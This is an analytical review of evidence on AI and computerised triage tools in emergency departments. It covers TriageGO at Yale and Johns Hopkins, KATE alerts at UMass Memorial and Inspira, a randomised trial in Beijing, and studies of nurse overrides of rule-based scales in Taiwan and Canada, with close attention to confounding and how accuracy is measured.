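Much of the growth was in level 5, which went from less than 1% of patients to almost 10%, according to Heather Gardner, who managed the department's clinical software. That is nearly the whole gain for levels 4 and 5 combined, so level 4 must have stayed about the same size, presumably because it gained patients from level 3 while losing others to level 5. Either the recommendations or the new definition of the levels changed nurses' choices, and Johns Hopkins introduced both at once, when it dropped ESI.

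The reported effects on timing are mixed. According to AHRQ, patients saw a clinician 10 minutes sooner after the change and admission decisions came 58 minutes sooner, but the time from arrival to discharge stayed the same. The maker's white paper reports that admission decisions came 35 minutes sooner. The main safety question when nurses start to use level 5 so freely is whether low-acuity patients are put at greater risk. Hinson (2023) reports that the low-acuity group grew without an increase in risk or length of stay for the patients in it.

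### Before and after at three Yale departments

The main study of nurses working with TriageGO is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025). It covers three emergency departments at Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, which introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The study compared the 180 days before each introduction with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits.

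Levin and colleagues later gave the number of visits at the middle and low levels, and subtraction gives the high-acuity row:

| Final level | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| High (1–2) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Middle (3) | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Low (4–5) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Over the same period, nurses gave a high-acuity level to 83.1% of critical-care patients (those who went to intensive care or died in hospital), up from 78.8% before the tool was introduced. The share they placed too low therefore fell by about a fifth. Detection of patients who needed emergency surgery did not change.

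Detection rose even though the share of patients rated high-acuity fell by 2.4 percentage points. Detection usually rises when nurses rate more patients as urgent, but assigning level 2 more readily can't explain a rise alongside a smaller high-acuity share. Either the nurses with the tool were identifying urgent patients more accurately, or the patients had become easier to sort.

The result is also better than forecasts for such tools. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 27 studies, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) projected that under various assumptions, AI-assisted triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. Most of the research behind such projections tests how well a model ranks patients by risk, and Ashour and El-Banna warn that good ranking doesn't establish better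 performance at the cut-offs a department would use. The Yale study at least measured the levels that nurses recorded in practice.

The kinds of patients at each level changed too. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study, reports that the high-acuity group included more older patients and the low-acuity group more younger ones. Chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients and shortness of breath among high-acuity patients. One would expect these changes from a tool that ranks people by predicted outcome, since most chest pain is not dangerous, especially in the young, while breathlessness in an older person often leads to admission.

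The median stay in the departments also fell, from 311 to 292 minutes, and Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. Reports of the gain for the sickest patients differ. Jikguard reports that high-acuity patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a notice for a promotional webinar with the researchers, gives a median reduction of 58 minutes, or 17.3%, for critically ill patients. Those figures imply an original time of about five and a half hours, so they presumably measure the time until intensive care or an operation, not the wait for a first examination.

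Taylor and colleagues used deaths and intensive-care admissions to check the triage levels. They did not establish whether the tool prevented any of these or otherwise improved patients' health.

### How much of the change was due to the tool

Nobody assigned patients or nurses to the tool at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Taylor and colleagues list seasonal trends among the study's limitations. If the first department switched on the tool on 19 May 2021, its "before" period ran from late November to mid-May and its "after" period from mid-May to mid-November. If the last department started on 4 April 2023, its "before" period ran from early October to early April. In both departments, the study would have compared mostly cold months with mostly warm ones. Pneumonia and flu are more common in winter, and sprains and cuts are more common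 in summer.

The period before TriageGO in the first department also included the Covid-19 winter of 2020–21, when many people with minor complaints stayed away from hospitals. Their return would have raised the share of low-acuity visits even without the software.

The visit counts limit how much this explanation can account for. The departments had 7,840 more visits in the second period. Even if every extra patient had a minor problem, low-acuity visits would have reached only 30.4% of the total, not 35.4%. Extra patients also can't explain why the number at level 3 fell by 4,478. Seasonal change might account for some of that drop, but its size is hard to attribute to the season when nurses had just begun to see recommendations designed to shrink level 3. The tool very probably changed how nurses used the scale.

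The 4.3-percentage-point rise in detection is less secure, because it comes from a small minority of patients and depends on who they were. For example, a summer with more serious road accidents would bring in more critically ill patients whom any nurse would recognise at once, so detection would rise even if nobody's judgement had improved. It would also rise if there were fewer cases that look mild at the front desk, such as slow winter pneumonia.

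The study's scoring also favours TriageGO. The tool is trained to predict death and intensive care, and the study scored nurses by whether their levels predicted the same outcomes. Nurses using ESI had been aiming for something a little different, such as giving level 2 to a suicidal patient who was in no physical danger. Using TriageGO should therefore have improved their scores somewhat, even if they became no better at recognising illness. That improvement is a real benefit if the department cares most about those outcomes, but it isn't quite the same as better judgement.

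The unchanged result for emergency surgery deserves some weight because the triage level has little influence on whether a surgeon operates. But surgery is also rarer, so a modest improvement would be easy to miss.

People connected with the tool's maker played a large part in the research on the Yale departments. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about fairness, has seven authors. Three of them list Beckman Coulter, the Danaher company that then sold TriageGO, as an affiliation, and two of those three led the analysis of the Yale data. The paper reports no research grant or outside funding, and the investigators did the work as part of their jobs. People with an interest in the result therefore helped make choices such as how long the comparison periods were and which factors to adjust for.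 This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, but no independent group has yet repeated the study elsewhere.

*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026), a summary for physicians, rates the evidence at level 2, or "Good". The study's size supports that rating better than its design does.

The deployment figures published in 2026 come from the same three departments and the same periods. Levin and colleagues calculated that emergency revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million after the tool was introduced, as the departments completed 9.6% more visits without more staff or space. The operating margin grew by $12.6 million if 70% of a department's costs are fixed, as hospital managers tend to assume, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same, as in many policy studies. Both estimates are valid only if the tool caused the extra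 visits, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any confounding in the original study carries over to their estimates.

Their paper says nurses were free to depart from the recommendations but doesn't report how often they agreed with them. The most informative evidence about overrides at Yale is the 2025 study's comparison of groups of nurses.

### Nurses who agreed often and nurses who agreed less

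Taylor and colleagues grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool and compared each group with what the tool would have achieved alone. As Jikguard quotes them, nurses with high agreement rates "generally outperformed the AI alone", while those with low rates "universally performed worse".

When a nurse accepts the recommended level, the nurse and the tool get the same score for that patient, so any difference between their total scores must come from the patients whose levels the nurse changed. If a group of nurses did better than the tool on a set of patients, their overrides helped on balance, and if they did worse, their overrides hurt on balance.

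In a hypothetical example, two groups each triage 100 patients who later have a critical-care outcome. The tool alone would have placed 80 of each group's patients in the high band.

| | High-agreement nurses | Low-agreement nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's high band contained | 80 | 80 |
| Nurses moved into the high band | 7 | 9 |
| Nurses moved out of it | 2 | 14 |
| Final high band contained | 85 | 75 |

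The low-agreement nurses in this example rescued more of the patients whom the tool had missed, 9 compared with 7, but did worse overall because they also moved 14 critically ill patients to less urgent levels. Overrides can therefore hurt on balance even when many of them are good. If a hospital told these nurses to stop overriding, it would prevent the 14 mistaken downgrades but also lose the 9 rescues.

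As the table also shows, the Yale result implies that if the groups differed from the tool in detecting critical-care patients, the high-agreement nurses moved more of these patients up than down, and the low-agreement nurses did the opposite. It doesn't show whether either group moved more patients up or down among the much larger number who turned out not to be critically ill.

Taylor and colleagues qualify their finding by noting that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (clinical decision support), and so may have been better at judging when to follow the tool.

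The high-agreement nurses were quite likely just more skilled. If so, their skill explains why their overrides were good, and the overrides still helped. But it is a reason to doubt that agreeing more often makes a nurse better. Pressing nurses to agree with every recommendation would give them all the tool's score, which would lower the skilled nurses' scores and raise the less skilled nurses' scores without improving their skill.

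Another reason to expect frequent overriders to do badly is that critical-care outcomes were concentrated in the high band. In the months after the introduction, the band held 24.9% of patients but 83.1% of those with a critical-care outcome, so a patient inside it was about 15 times as likely to have that outcome as a patient outside it. If the tool's own high band was similar, a random downgrade would move a critically ill patient out of the band about 15 times as often as a random upgrade would move one into it. A nurse whose overrides are little better than guesses will therefore usually do worse than the tool, and more overrides will widen the gap. The low-agreement nurses may have done worse than the tool without being bad at triage, only by acting on doubts that were too weak to justify a change.

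By the same logic, random changes would have lowered the high-agreement nurses' score, so to beat the tool they probably knew something it didn't. Or they may have mostly moved patients up, since a larger high band catches more critically ill people by its size alone. We could rule this out only if they matched or beat the tool on over-triage as well as on detection. The word "generally" suggests that they did well on most measures but perhaps not on all. The word "universally", used for the low-agreement nurses, is harder to explain by a tendency to move patients in one direction, because moving patients down worsens detection but reduces over-triage. If these nurses did worse on both, they were changing the wrong patients' levels.

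All this holds only if Taylor and colleagues scored the tool on the same patients as the nurses in each group. Each department had its own model, and some models probably worked better than others. If low-agreement nurses were concentrated in one department and the researchers compared them with the tool's average across all three, a difference could appear that their overrides didn't cause. The same could happen if one group worked more night shifts and saw a different mix of patients.

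The overrides may also have changed the outcomes used to judge them. A patient whom a nurse moves down from level 2 waits longer and may need intensive care as a result, while a patient whom a nurse rightly moves up may avoid intensive care because treatment starts early. Both effects make the overrides look like worse judgements than they were, so they could explain part of why low-agreement nurses did worse, but not why high-agreement nurses did better.

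The nurses' performance in the months before the tool arrived could help test whether skill explains the gap between the groups. Many of the same nurses were presumably already triaging patients then, using ESI without recommendations. If those who later agreed often with the tool were already detecting more critically ill patients than their colleagues, greater skill would explain much of the gap. If the two groups had performed equally well, it would be more plausible that the way they used the tool caused the gap. A randomised trial that showed the recommendation for some patients and hid it for others would provide more evidence. It would show how often nurses in each group differed from the tool without seeing its recommendation, and how many of the critically ill patients among those disagreements they placed correctly.

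## Tools that warn the nurse of a possible triage error

Unlike TriageGO, KATE gives its own level only after the nurse has chosen one. James Lakes, the president of Mednition, described the steps to HIStalk (2025), a health-technology news site. The nurse assesses the patient and enters an ESI level, and KATE then calculates its own from the nurse's entries and the patient's medical record, including past illnesses and medicines that the nurse has little time to look up. If the two levels differ, the nurse gets a message with KATE's level and the reasons for it, and can change or keep the original level. Suspected sepsis triggers an alert whatever level the nurse chose.

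Ken Shanahan, who runs emergency medicine at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester, Massachusetts, gave examples of KATE's alerts in Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*. The hospital has used KATE since February 2023. A patient with a fever may not mention a weakened immune system, so the nurse picks too low an urgency, and the alert brings up the condition from the record. Or a nurse may swap two numbers while typing and enter a heart rate of 18. A nurse may also have good reason to ignore an alert, such as when a fast heart rate triggers it but the patient has already explained that hospitals make them anxious.

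### Counting accepted alerts

The natural measure of adherence to a warning tool is the switch fraction, or acceptance rate, which is the share of alerts after which the nurse adopts the software's level. A hospital can calculate it from routine data, but it counts some useful alerts as rejected. For example, an alert may lead a nurse to correct a mistyped heart rate of 18 for a patient with a sprained wrist. The alert has then worked as intended, but it counts as rejected because the nurse keeps the patient at level 4.

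Nurses also sometimes enter a first level that they don't believe is right. UMass Memorial has a rapid flow area for patients whom staff can treat and discharge within a couple of hours. According to Shanahan, some nurses used to give sicker patients a less urgent level so that those patients would go there and see a clinician sooner. If an alert stops a nurse from doing this, the final level improves, but the nurse's opinion of the patient hasn't changed.

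Nurses may also learn from the alerts, which makes acceptance rates hard to compare over time. Suppose that in the first month, nurses' first levels differ from the software's for 300 of 1,000 patients, and they accept 150 of the 300 alerts. A year later, they have learned from the clear-cut alerts, so only 180 of 1,000 patients produce alerts, mostly debatable ones, and the nurses accept 54. The acceptance rate has dropped from 50% to 30%, although final agreement with the software has risen from 85% to 87.4%. Interpreting an acceptance rate therefore also requires the number of alerts per patient.

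Neither Mednition nor its client hospitals appear to have published an acceptance rate, though the company could presumably calculate one. Lakes told HIStalk that nurses who don't act on an alert typically document why, and that Mednition's doctors and nurses review those reasons and use them to improve the model.

The closest public figures are two counts from KATE's launch. My TechDecisions' *Mednition KATE Decision Support Solution* (2019), based on a company announcement, reports that at Adventist Health White Memorial in Los Angeles, 500 high-risk patients avoided the waiting room and 250 patients went to the fast track instead of the main queue. If both counts came from accepted alerts over the same period, two thirds of the changes were to a higher acuity level. The announcement gives neither the period nor the number of alerts, so the counts can't be used to calculate a rate.

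### The 2020 validation

In *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of KATE on past visits to two US hospitals. No nurse saw an alert, so the study measures how accurate the software's acuity levels were, not how nurses responded to them.

KATE, unlike TriageGO, learns to predict the ESI level itself. Ivanov and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to emergencies such as low blood sugar, severe allergic reactions and opioid overdoses. Many of these patients recover quickly, so a model trained on deaths and intensive care may underestimate their urgency.

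Nurses record much of what they learn as free text. The software splits this text into phrases and matches them against a medical dictionary, so that it treats "chest pain", "denies chest pain" and "history of myocardial infarction" as three separate facts. A method called gradient boosting then builds a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

A model trained on the levels nurses gave would reproduce their mistakes, so the researchers had a team of two emergency physicians and an expert triage nurse reread 19,652 training records and correct the levels where necessary. For the test, three clinicians separately reviewed 800 randomly chosen records with the hospital's levels hidden, and settled disagreements by discussion and the ESI handbook. They dropped 71 records that had too little information or on which they couldn't agree.

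| Correct level according to the clinicians | Records | KATE correct | Nurses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 145 | 80.0% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 277 | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 210 | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 92 | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| All | 729 | 75.9% | 59.8% |

KATE did about as well as the individual clinicians, who matched the final agreed level 71.5% to 77.6% of the time. The level-2 row shows the share of true level-2 patients who got level 2, which the paper describes more loosely as accuracy at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. KATE gave level 2 to 116 of these 145 patients, and the nurses gave it to 60. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance. KATE didn't achieve it by moving everyone up, since it over-triaged 6.9% of true level-3 patients, compared with 7.9% for the nurses.

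Hospital admission provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the clinicians' opinions. KATE put 60% of the patients who were later admitted in levels 1 and 2, while the nurses put only 36% there. Based on the published rates, KATE also put more patients in those levels overall, roughly 140 of the 729 compared with the nurses' 85 or so. The two increases are nearly proportional, so the extra patients seem to have been about as likely to need admission as those the nurses had already picked. This favours KATE, because enlarging a high-acuity group usually brings in healthier patients.

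The comparison was still somewhat unfair to the nurses. The clinicians and KATE judged each patient only from the written record, while the nurse had seen the patient. If a nurse kept a patient at level 3 because the fast heartbeat was plainly caused by nerves, and didn't write that down, the reviewers would probably have marked it as an error. The largest group of high-risk cases in the test was 35 patients with a markedly fast heart rate, where KATE scored 97% and the nurses 37%. KATE had also trained on corrections from the study's clinical team, so it had learned that team's interpretation of ESI. Mednition paid for the study and employed or contracted all but one of its authors.

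The researchers chose the 19,652 training records because a preliminary version of KATE had assigned a different acuity level than the nurse, so each record would have triggered an alert. The clinicians agreed with the nurse in 7,970 of them, or 41%. In the rest they changed the level, though not necessarily to KATE's. A nurse who accepted all of those alerts would therefore have been wrong at least four times in ten. The finished model was better, but the best acceptance rate is probably still well below 100%.

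### Results from UMass Memorial and Inspira

At UMass Memorial, ESI accuracy rose from 55% before KATE to 65% after nearly 18 months, according to the Worcester Business Journal. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Shanahan later said accuracy had risen from around 55% to "65%, 70%". Neither article explains how the hospital decided which levels were accurate.

Several other things changed at the same time. The Business Journal mentions that the hospital "updated its ESI", probably by moving to version 5, and TechTarget mentions other quality projects in the department. Accuracy may also have been unusually low at the start. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* describes Covid surges, a local nurses' strike and a new hospital-at-home programme that drew experienced staff away. Accuracy might have recovered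 somewhat without any software as the staff settled down.

The same article cites an internal review which found that KATE "could have" flagged sepsis patients an hour earlier than the usual process. That finding doesn't show that anybody treated those patients sooner. Shanahan also describes an alert on the first day that caught the same error the hospital had recently investigated, and an ignored alert that proved right when the patient soon had a seizure. These stories are good evidence that some alerts are right, but they don't show how many. UMass Memorial Health, the hospital's parent group, extended KATE to seven emergency departments in April 2025. Its announcement gives no figures for accuracy or alerts.

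Inspira Health, a group of four hospitals in southern New Jersey, introduced KATE in mid-2024. Inspira's figures come from Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*, a sponsored article about a discussion that Mednition co-hosted. Before KATE, nurses under-triaged 23.2% of all visits and 51.1% of high-risk presentations. Afterwards, the high-risk figure fell to 39.9%. The article doesn't include a later figure for all visits. It also doesn't cover over-triage in either period, so nurses may simply have been rating more patients as urgent.

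Inspira, too, was making other changes. It created two new jobs, a flow nurse who manages the movement of patients and a resuscitation nurse who looks after the sickest. It also began using dashboards of each nurse's performance to decide who needed more teaching. The new jobs may explain the faster heart tracings and stroke treatment better than they explain the triage levels. The dashboards and teaching could well have improved the triage levels even without the alerts.

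Inspira's 23.2% is seven times the under-triage rate that Sax and colleagues found at Kaiser based on the treatment patients needed. It is much closer to the 19.8% among nurses in KATE's validation. Inspira was therefore probably measuring departures from ESI rather than missed emergencies, which raises the question of who or what decided the correct ESI level.

### When the tool marks the exam

Inspira probably measured under-triage by comparing the nurses' acuity levels with KATE's. The Becker's article reports that KATE's predictions appeared on more than 90% of emergency records after the rollout, up from 80% before it. For predictions to exist before the rollout, the software must have been running on the records without showing nurses the results. Having experts reread every record to get an under-triage rate would have been much more work than comparing the two sets of levels.

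KATE seems to have played this role in research as well. The Emergency Nurses Association's *ENA Study* (2023) describes how the association's research director and a Mednition analyst used KATE to review more than 9,600 records of older patients with heart attacks or heart failure. According to the release, nurses assigned the triage ratings, which were "also calculated by KATE".

Using the tool's level as the right answer makes accuracy identical to agreement. Each accepted alert then counts as an improvement, whether or not it helped the patient:

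Measured accuracy after alerts = first agreement + (1 − first agreement) × acceptance rate

In AONL's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nursing* (2022), a Mednition-sponsored discussion among nurse executives, the chief nurse of Adventist Health said that nurses who followed KATE's alerts improved their accuracy by 21%. If accuracy was measured by agreement with KATE's level, following the alerts would almost inevitably have raised it.

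To see how much can go wrong, suppose nurses see 1,000 patients, agree with the software on 550 and accept 100 of the 450 alerts. By the software's yardstick, accuracy rises from 55% to 65% in every case. By an independent expert's yardstick, the result depends on which alerts they accepted:

| Accepted alerts where the software was right | Accepted alerts where the nurse had been right | Change by the software's yardstick | Change by the expert's yardstick |
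|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | +10 points | +8 points |
| 60 | 40 | +10 points | +2 points |
| 40 | 60 | +10 points | −2 points |

The dashboard would look the same in all three cases. It would also count a nurse's correct rejection of an alert as an error. If managers used such scores to choose nurses for extra teaching, nurses would have a reason to accept alerts they knew were wrong, and the scores would rise further.

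The example deliberately uses UMass Memorial's numbers. If the hospital's accuracy figures measure agreement with KATE, and if nurses' first choices didn't change, the figures imply that nurses accepted a net 22% of alerts at first, rising to 33% if accuracy reached 70%. Inspira's fall in high-risk under-triage, from 51.1% to 39.9%, also works out at 22%. These acceptance rates are guesses. One reason to doubt them is that 55% initial agreement would mean alerts for almost half of patients, whereas Lakes stresses how seldom KATE interrupts. Perhaps many small differences produce no alert, or UMass Memorial measured accuracy against a different standard.

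Agreement with KATE has some value as a measure, since KATE matched expert clinicians about three times in four. The Emergency Nurses Association's study also found that more accurate triage was associated with better compliance with national standards of care for heart attacks and heart failure, which KATE doesn't control. But a patient with textbook symptoms is more likely to get both the right level and the right treatment, so this correlation doesn't show that correcting a level improves care. A more convincing test would cost little compared with the software. A hospital could have outside clinicians assign levels to a sample of a few hundred visits from before and after the rollout, without seeing the nurse's level or KATE's, much as Ivanov and colleagues did.

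### A trial in Beijing

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, avoided this problem by judging a warning tool by where patients ended up. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied injured children in Taiwan.) They worked at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, where triage has four levels. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to the resuscitation room, and those at levels 3 and 4 wait. About 1.1% of the waiting patients end up in the resuscitation room within 24 hours, most of them within four hours. The researchers call these cases life-threatening mistriage. Their software is designed to detect only these cases, so it can warn only of under-triage.

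The model was simple by today's standards. It used age, sex, time and means of arrival, and some vital signs, but not the breathing rate, temperature or even the chief complaint, because the old records were too incomplete. For each patient it displayed a relative risk and how much each factor contributed to it. If the software flagged a patient, the nurse was to call a supervising physician, who decided whether the patient should go to the resuscitation room.

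The trial ran for 60 days in March and April 2020. The researchers picked 30 days at random for ordinary triage and used the software on the other 30. Mistriage occurred in 110 of 8,839 patients (1.2%) on ordinary days and 72 of 7,936 (0.9%) on software days, about 27 fewer than expected at the ordinary rate.

The reported p-value is 0.037, so if the software made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in 27. The true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 0.65 percentage points. The test also treats patients as independent, although the researchers randomised days, and patients who come on the same day share the same staff and crowding. If that made the variance of the daily results even 15% larger than the test assumes, the p-value would rise above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The researchers don't mention any adjustment for this. The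 result is encouraging, but it could easily be a fluke, and the study needs to be repeated with more days.

The software also added to doctors' work. Nurses called a physician 2,283 times on software days and 1,836 times on ordinary days, an increase of 24%. The increase per patient was about 38%, because there were fewer patients on software days. This amounts to about 24 additional calls for each case of mistriage avoided, which may be worthwhile, since a call takes minutes and the missed patients were in danger. If the reduction in mistriage was real, the flags were well targeted, because the same number of extra calls about randomly chosen patients would have caught at most about 10 cases, compared with 27.

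It is also possible that the display mainly made nurses more willing to consult a physician. Liu and colleagues write that busy nurses had been reluctant to call one unless a patient clearly didn't fit the level from the standard system, and that the software made them more confident about calling. They don't report how many patients the software flagged, how often a flag led to a call, or how often the physician then moved the patient, so this study also lacks an acceptance rate. They also didn't count the patients whom physicians sent to the resuscitation room unnecessarily.

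## Overrides of rule-based computerised triage

Hospitals that use TriageGO or KATE have published almost nothing on whether nurses who override the software mostly rate patients as more urgent or less urgent than it suggests. There is better evidence from older software. Some hospitals in Taiwan and Canada apply their ordinary triage scale with a computer program, which suggests a level that the nurse can override by giving a reason. The program stores both levels, so researchers can count overrides in each direction. The data also come from real patients, whose place in the queue depended on the nurse's choice.

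### From complaint to level by fixed rules

The Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale (TTAS) is adapted from the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS), the standard scale in Canada. In TTAS, the nurse first picks the patient's main complaint from a list of 132 entries for illness and 47 for injury. The program then applies first-order modifiers, such as vital signs and how the injury happened. A child hurt in a high-risk accident is assigned level 2 or above, even if the child's vital signs are good. Second-order modifiers cover particular situations, such as sexual assault.

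The limits for vital signs are numerical. Liu and colleagues, who studied injured children in Taiwan, describe limits under which a heart rate of 140 counts as abnormally fast and one of 50 as abnormally slow.

Suppose an 18-month-old falls off a sofa and arrives screaming, with a bump on his forehead and a heart rate of 155. This is over the limit, so the program suggests level 2, which calls for reassessment within 10 minutes. Then the boy settles in his mother's arms, looks alert and reaches for a toy. The nurse changes the level to 3, which calls for reassessment within 30 minutes, and records that crying raised his heart rate.

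A machine-learning tool would weigh a child's heart rate together with the child's age. If its training data included enough toddlers, it could learn that a rate of 155 is much less worrying at 18 months than at 15 years. A fixed limit ignores age unless somebody writes it into the rule. A bad rule makes the same mistake with every patient who crosses the limit, so nurses soon learn to recognise it, whereas a trained model's mistakes are usually harder to predict.

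### Injured children in six Taiwanese departments

Liu and colleagues examined visits by 45,364 injured children between 2015 and 2019 at two academic centres, two regional hospitals and two district hospitals. Most injuries were minor, and about half were to the head or neck. The triage nurses had more than three years of emergency experience and at least three months of training in the scale.

Nurses changed the program's level for 1,144 children (2.52%) and accepted it for the rest. Of these overrides, 1,095 (95.7%) were downward and 49 were upward. Nurses could have moved up any child not already at level 1, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the small number of upward overrides.

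The overall override rate was low, but overrides were concentrated at level 2. Of the 1,144 children whose levels nurses changed, the program had put 1,052 in level 2. Nurses rejected 18% of its level-2 suggestions and about 0.2% of the others. Judging by the totals at each level before and after, at most 20 of the 49 upward overrides moved a child into high acuity. The other 29 or more were changes such as level 4 to level 3.

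The recorded reasons explain the direction of the overrides. In 1,083 cases, the child had an abnormal heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen saturation but looked well and had been in a minor accident. Nurses attributed 447 of these readings to fear or irritability in strange surroundings, and 80 to severe pain. Another 34 children had normal vital signs but looked acutely ill, and 15 seemed well but were inconsolable. These last two groups total 49, so they are presumably the upward overrides.

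Children under three account for 83% of all the overrides, and the rate falls steadily with age:

| Age | Children | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 363 | 49 | 13.5% |
| 3 months to under 3 years | 13,433 | 896 | 6.7% |
| 3 to under 6 years | 5,379 | 115 | 2.1% |
| 6 to under 9 years | 3,116 | 21 | 0.7% |
| 9 to under 12 years | 6,613 | 27 | 0.4% |
| 12 to under 18 years | 16,460 | 36 | 0.2% |

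The median heart rate was 150 beats per minute among children whose triage level the nurses changed, and 101 among the rest. Young children's hearts beat faster than adults' even at rest, and crying speeds them up further. Liu and colleagues suggest the underlying problem is that these scales were first made for adults and only later extended to children. They recommend giving vital signs less weight in the youngest age groups.

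Nurses rarely overrode rules based on clearer signs of danger. They changed no levels among the 80 children with the lowest consciousness scores or the 218 with suspected abuse, and only one among the 212 injured in high-energy accidents.

Liu and colleagues also suggest revising the rules for head and neck injuries, which made up 62% of the overrides, but the case for this is weaker. After adjustment for age, heart rate and other factors, the odds of an override were only 18% higher for head or neck injuries than for arm or leg injuries. Most of the apparent effect probably arises because the children with head injuries were often toddlers with fast heart rates.

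### Why the rate differed between hospitals

| Type of hospital | Children | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic centre | 25,838 | 386 | 1.5% |
| Regional | 12,750 | 482 | 3.8% |
| District | 6,776 | 276 | 4.1% |

This difference grows after adjusting for the patients' characteristics, so they don't explain it. The adjusted odds of an override were about six times as high in regional hospitals as in academic centres, and nine times as high in district hospitals. Academic centres evidently saw many young children with fast heart rates, but nurses there left more of these children at the suggested level.

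Liu and colleagues think that nurses in academic centres had more experience with critically injured children and so had fewer over-triaged patients to correct. But the program applies the same rules everywhere, so experience could reduce over-triage only by changing what the nurse enters. For example, a nurse who waits for a child to stop crying before taking the pulse gets a lower reading and a less urgent suggestion, which she then has no need to override. Nurses in academic centres may also have been more cautious about downgrading, or more willing to leave the correction to a doctor, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

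### Did the overrides help?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the nurses' changes improved the scale. Their main evidence is a small rise in the C-statistic, which for hospital admission went from 0.75 with the program's levels to 0.77 with the nurses'. Those scores also depend on other information about each child. The C-statistic for the levels alone, calculated from the published admission rates, is about 0.64 for the program and 0.65 for the nurses, so the improvement is real but very small.

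The same rates also show where the admitted children ended up. Liu and colleagues' count of admitted children includes 30 who died in the emergency department.

| Level | Program: children | Program: admitted | Nurses: children | Nurses: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 90 | 176 | 90 |
| 2 | 5,753 | 616 | 4,704 | 588 |
| 3 | 30,401 | 1,699 | 31,347 | 1,724 |
| 4 | 8,664 | 76 | 8,800 | 79 |
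| 5 | 344 | 1 | 337 | 1 |

The overrides moved a net 1,075 children out of high acuity, 28 of whom the hospital later admitted. The share of all admitted children who were rated high acuity fell from 28.4% under the program's levels to 27.3% under the nurses'. By that measure the overrides did slight harm, even though the C-statistic improved. Both results are possible because the C-statistic can also rise when children who go home are moved to lower acuity, and about 37 such children left high acuity for each admitted child who did.

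The nurses were not choosing at random. A random selection of 1,075 high-acuity children would have included about 127 (12%) who needed admission. The children the nurses moved down had an admission rate of about 2.6%, lower than the 5.6% among children the program itself had put in level 3, so on average they did belong at level 3 or below.

The averages do not show the children for whom the override may have been a mistake. Of the 1,144 children whose level nurses changed, 20 went to an ordinary ward, 9 went to intensive care and 1 died in the department. Because the high-acuity total fell by 28, nurses must have moved at least 28 of these 30 children out of high acuity (level 1 or 2), including at least seven of the nine who went to intensive care.

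The nurses' choice of which children's levels to change also looks weakest for intensive care. The children whose levels they changed went to ordinary wards much less often than the others (1.7% against 4.4%), but to intensive care nearly as often (0.8% against 1.1%). Nine intensive care cases are too few to show whether the intensive care rates really differ.

It is unknown whether the overrides hurt any of these children. Some may have gone to intensive care only for observation after a head injury. Others may have looked well at the desk and deteriorated later, which no triage nurse could have foreseen. A few may have got worse because they waited. The extra wait was probably short, since the scale's interval goes from 10 minutes to 30 and doctors could read the program's original level in the notes. Someone could find out by reading the 30 charts and comparing the nurse's reason with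 what happened next. This would take a few days and give better evidence of the overrides' safety than the C-statistic does.

Emergency surgery raises the same concern with even fewer cases. Only two of the children whose level nurses changed had it, and the counts imply that nurses had moved both down from high acuity. Liu and colleagues defined emergency surgery as going from the department to the operating room within 90 minutes, so neither child can have waited very long. But if a downgrade had delayed a child's operation past 90 minutes, that child would not have been counted, so the level can affect the outcome used to judge it.

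Even if the overrides were safe, a better rule might have achieved most of the benefit. If the program had handled the 1,083 misleading readings correctly, only 61 overrides would have remained, about one for every 740 children. The study therefore shows that experienced nurses can correct a crude rule, but it provides much less evidence that they could improve on a tool that already accounts for age.

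### Two nurses with the same program

In 2003 a large Canadian teaching hospital began using eTRIAGE, a web-based version of CTAS. The nurse selects a complaint, the program displays the criteria for that complaint and generates a level, and the nurse can override it with an explanation such as "impression of higher acuity". In *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*, Dong, Bullard and colleagues (2007) had a duty nurse and then a study nurse assess the same adult patients with eTRIAGE. The duty nurse's level determined the patient's care. The study nurse did not see the duty nurse's result, and her own level was not entered in the patient's chart.

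The study had two phases, with extra training for the duty nurses before the second. Added together, the results are:

| | Duty nurses | Study nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,068 | 1,068 |
| Overrides | 24 (2.2%) | 97 (9.1%) |
| Upward | 14 | 27 |
| Downward | 10 | 70 |
| Patients with a final level of 1 or 2 | 145 | 225 |

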